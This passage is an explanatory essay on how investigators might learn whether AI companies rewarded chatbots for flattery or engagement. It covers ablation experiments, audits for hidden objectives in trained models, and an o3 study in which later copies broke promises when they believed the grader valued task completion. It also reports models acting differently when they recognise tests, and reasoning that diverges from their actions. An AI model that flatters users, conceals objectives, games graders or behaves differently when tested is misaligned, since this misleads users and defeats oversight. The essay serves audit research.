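6. Test every copy on measures chosen in advance, using graders who don't know which copy wrote which answer.

The shuffled scores help separate two explanations OpenAI gave for HH. One is that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, copies trained on the real scores should flatter more than those trained on shuffled scores. The other is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, in which case even shuffled scores should increase flattery compared with having no thumbs-up signal.

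The tests should cover agreement with false claims, needless follow-up questions and how the model responds when users say goodbye, with separate results for users who seem lonely or dependent. They should also cover accuracy and helpfulness, since a signal that makes answers much better may be worth correcting rather than removing. To investigate persuasion, the company would remove the signal for purchases or changed opinions and measure how much each copy persuades people who haven't asked for an argument. To investigate loyalty, it would remove any grading rule that favours the company and count how often each copy recommends the company's products.

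The invented results below show why the company should train several copies. Each figure is the percentage of false claims that a copy agreed with.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, with the signal | 18 | 21 | 19 | 19.3 |
| Company A, without it | 12 | 14 | 13 | 13.0 |
| Company B, with the signal | 13 | 22 | 16 | 17.0 |
| Company B, without it | 12 | 19 | 14 | 15.0 |

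At company A, the gap of 6.3 points is about six times its standard error, so the signal almost certainly increased agreement. At company B, the gap of 2 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.4 and could easily be due to chance. If company B had trained only the first copy with the signal and the second copy without it, the company would have concluded that the signal reduced agreement.

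Company B's result doesn't clear it either, because the test was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase. The company should say beforehand how large an increase would matter, perhaps 2 points. The result would count against the charge if the whole margin of error fell below that threshold, for dependent users as well as everyone else. If both sets of copies were equally flattering, the cause would probably be something they shared, such as the fine-tuning examples. That would fit the by-product view.

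A clean result would rule out a problem only in the signal that the company tested. It would take separate comparisons to test the effects of choosing fine-tuning examples for their warmth or releases for their retention. A bad result wouldn't prove that anyone meant to reward flattery, but it would establish when the company learned of the problem, and investigators could then see what the company did next.

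OpenAI may already have had much of what it needed for such a comparison in April 2025, since its engineers had tested the update's changes separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after HH failed, teams examined its components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI is more cautious in its public account, where it calls its findings an "early assessment", says each change "may have played a part", and gives no measurements. The teams' internal findings would be among the most useful documents an investigator could request.

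### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Investigators might have a model but no reliable records of how the company trained it, especially if someone had given it a secret loyalty. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether people could discover a model's hidden objective. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, and it learned to satisfy those preferences even when this made its answers worse. They then trained it to conceal this objective.

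Four teams who didn't know the objective searched for it, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data and could study its internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure might reflect its skill or luck as well as its access.

Bricken and colleagues (2025) made such searches repeatable by having AI investigators, instead of human teams, examine the same model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the approach to 56 versions of a Llama model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, encouraging emotional bonds, promoting itself or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. The investigator, a version of Claude, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden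 behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Another model that forced the target to begin its answers with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Another model that made the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model that made the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

Tools for reading the models' internal activity helped with some targets but did worse than the best of these methods. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent with the hardest.

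Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion were among the easier behaviours to find because they appeared in ordinary answers. Praise reserved for researchers from Anthropic was much harder to find, and the investigator rarely discovered it by chatting with the model. But when the investigator made two such models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. The same method might reveal a chatbot that flatters only lonely users, if the chatbot tended to invent lonely users.

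Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses also leaves plenty of room for false positives. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have. A lead from an audit like this needs checking against fresh conversations and, where possible, training data. Even then, it would show what the model does but not whether someone planted the behaviour or training produced it by accident.

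### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its users want. On most tasks, such a model behaves exactly like one whose goal is to help, because the grader rewards helpful answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two kinds of model.

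Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described graders as preferring one style of code and users as preferring another, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. If each copy then wrote in the style its documents linked to graders, it was following graders' preferences over users'.

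The documents had to describe conflicting preferences for the grader and the users. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users.

The researchers applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later copies more often sided with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. How often they sided with users over leadership changed comparatively little.

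In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing its task. The documents said either that the grader wanted the task finished and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader wanted the task finished | Believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
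|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on whether it predicted that honesty would score well. A model like this might also stop flattering people when it detects a sycophancy test, so outside testing could understate how much it flatters them.

The experiment used coding tasks and a single training run, and the copies were not the version OpenAI released. A researcher could adapt it to engagement by teaching one copy that graders reward long conversations while users want short ones, and teaching the other the opposite. A large difference in how the copies behaved would show that the model was likely to pursue engagement if it came to believe that engagement earned reward. It wouldn't show that the developer had ever rewarded long conversations, because the researcher would have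 introduced that belief.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can search it for signs of a motive. A line such as "praise will bring this user back" would be worth following up. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down. In tests of two o3 copies, Højmark and colleagues found written reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so some of those actions must have come without any written reasoning about the grader.

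Models can also write reasoning that doesn't match what they then do. Some recognised that researchers were testing them and sided with users because they thought the test would reward it. Someone who read only the final answers would have concluded that those models were loyal to users.

A model's output can't show why managers chose its reward signals unless the text it was trained on or given included that information. If a model writes that its maker wants people to stay longer, it may be repeating a newspaper article.

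### Courts and regulators

Courts have the broadest power to obtain a company's records. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. The families suing OpenAI could ask for launch memos, A/B test results and the findings about HH. Someone suing Character.ai's maker could ask for the data and scores it used to train its characters.

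These documents may not become public. Judges often allow companies to share them under confidentiality orders, and a settlement can end a case before trial. Character.ai's maker and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. A lawsuit can also prompt a company to admit something without discovery. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This admission was about a safety failure, not about whether OpenAI rewarded its models for engagement.

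In its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots, the FTC asked companies directly about engagement and about how they test for harm before and after release. It used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The agency also has to protect trade secrets, so a public report may describe general practices and leave out each company's reward signals.

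The European Union's AI Act bans systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether or not the developer intended the distortion, so a regulator wouldn't have to find a memo proving intent. The regulator would still have to show that significant harm had occurred or was reasonably likely, and mild flattery probably doesn't cause that much harm.

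Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. Those rules require developers to document how they trained a model, including what they designed it to optimise for. Of the routine legal duties described here, this is the closest to requiring a list of reward signals. But developers give the documentation to regulators on request, not to the public, and they could describe their aims in very general terms.

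California's companion chatbot law, passed in 2025, is less useful for finding this evidence because a company could comply without telling anyone what it had rewarded in training. The law requires companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind known minors to take breaks, and eventually to report on crisis referrals. It also lets people sue over violations.

### Investors and staff

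A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose how it earns its money and what might threaten its business. Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale disclosed its revenue and its lack of advertising, which bears on whether the company would gain from engagement. Reporting daily users to investors as a main measure of success is further evidence that a company's leaders are pushing for engagement. But filings seldom describe reward signals. Their greater value may be that investors can sue over false statements, which makes it riskier for a company to claim that it doesn't optimise for time spent when its training records show otherwise.

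Staff have revealed more about launch decisions at OpenAI than any of these legal routes have. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The accounts of HH's success with return visits, the warnings about its manner and the "Code Orange" memo all come from those interviews. Several people confirmed the main points, so those points are fairly reliable. But employees can describe only what they saw and remember, and a product manager may not know how much weight a reward signal had.

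### Assessors at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace.

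The new terms give METR more freedom to publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. Under the October arrangement, the company can't veto METR's conclusions but can still require some redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

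METR has already used its greater access to study a different subject. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

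### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the scopes they have described mentions engagement, retention or users' attachment:

| Assessor | Main subject | Closest connection to engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | A planned report on what training gives models an incentive to do |
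| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Freedom to set its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Manipulation |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | None named |

Some of these assessors will see records that an investigator of engagement would want, but they will be looking for something else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering Apollo training data, saved copies of models and records of changes to training. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines its question as whether models subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. That question doesn't cover a chatbot that openly flatters people because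 its reward favours flattery.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, comes closest. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will have six weeks from early December to review selected internal tests, transcripts from earlier training runs and a handful of models. If OpenAI's tests for manipulation never involve a lonely user saying goodnight, Transluce could point that out. It can request more access, and will report what OpenAI granted or refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't publicly warn about an unreleased version like HH, but it can report its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

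Sam Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers were disappointed with the result. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap for questions about engagement, because staff discussed HH's sycophancy in a Slack channel and the "Code Orange" message also went out on Slack.

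Conversations with staff won't fully replace those messages. Apollo's assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, but if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who believed that managers had ignored a warning would have good reason to call a journalist instead. NPR quotes OpenAI as saying that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

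### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Anthropic says that information about its safety work could help people misuse its models, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. A competitor could save months of experiments by copying a list of reward signals and their weights. Training data may also contain users' private conversations, which companies should not publish even to show whether a model was trained to flatter.

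These reasons apply most strongly to the records that would best show what a company rewarded, since the reward signals and their weights are details of training. Data on users' approval may also be valuable because it shows what customers like. A company could therefore sincerely claim that the most incriminating evidence against it is a trade secret.

Delaying publication of assessors' findings can make those findings harder to verify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. For a security flaw, the delay protects people from attackers. If assessors found that a model flattered its users, fixing it would help those users, but OpenAI could also retrain the model before anyone outside the company could test the old version. Assessors would need to save the original version and report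 how it behaved.

An assessor could still publish a useful result without revealing how the company trains its models. It could supervise a comparison of copies trained with and without users' feedback, check the data privately, and report that the feedback raised agreement with false claims by six points, or by less than two. A competitor could learn nearly as much by running the experiment on its own model.
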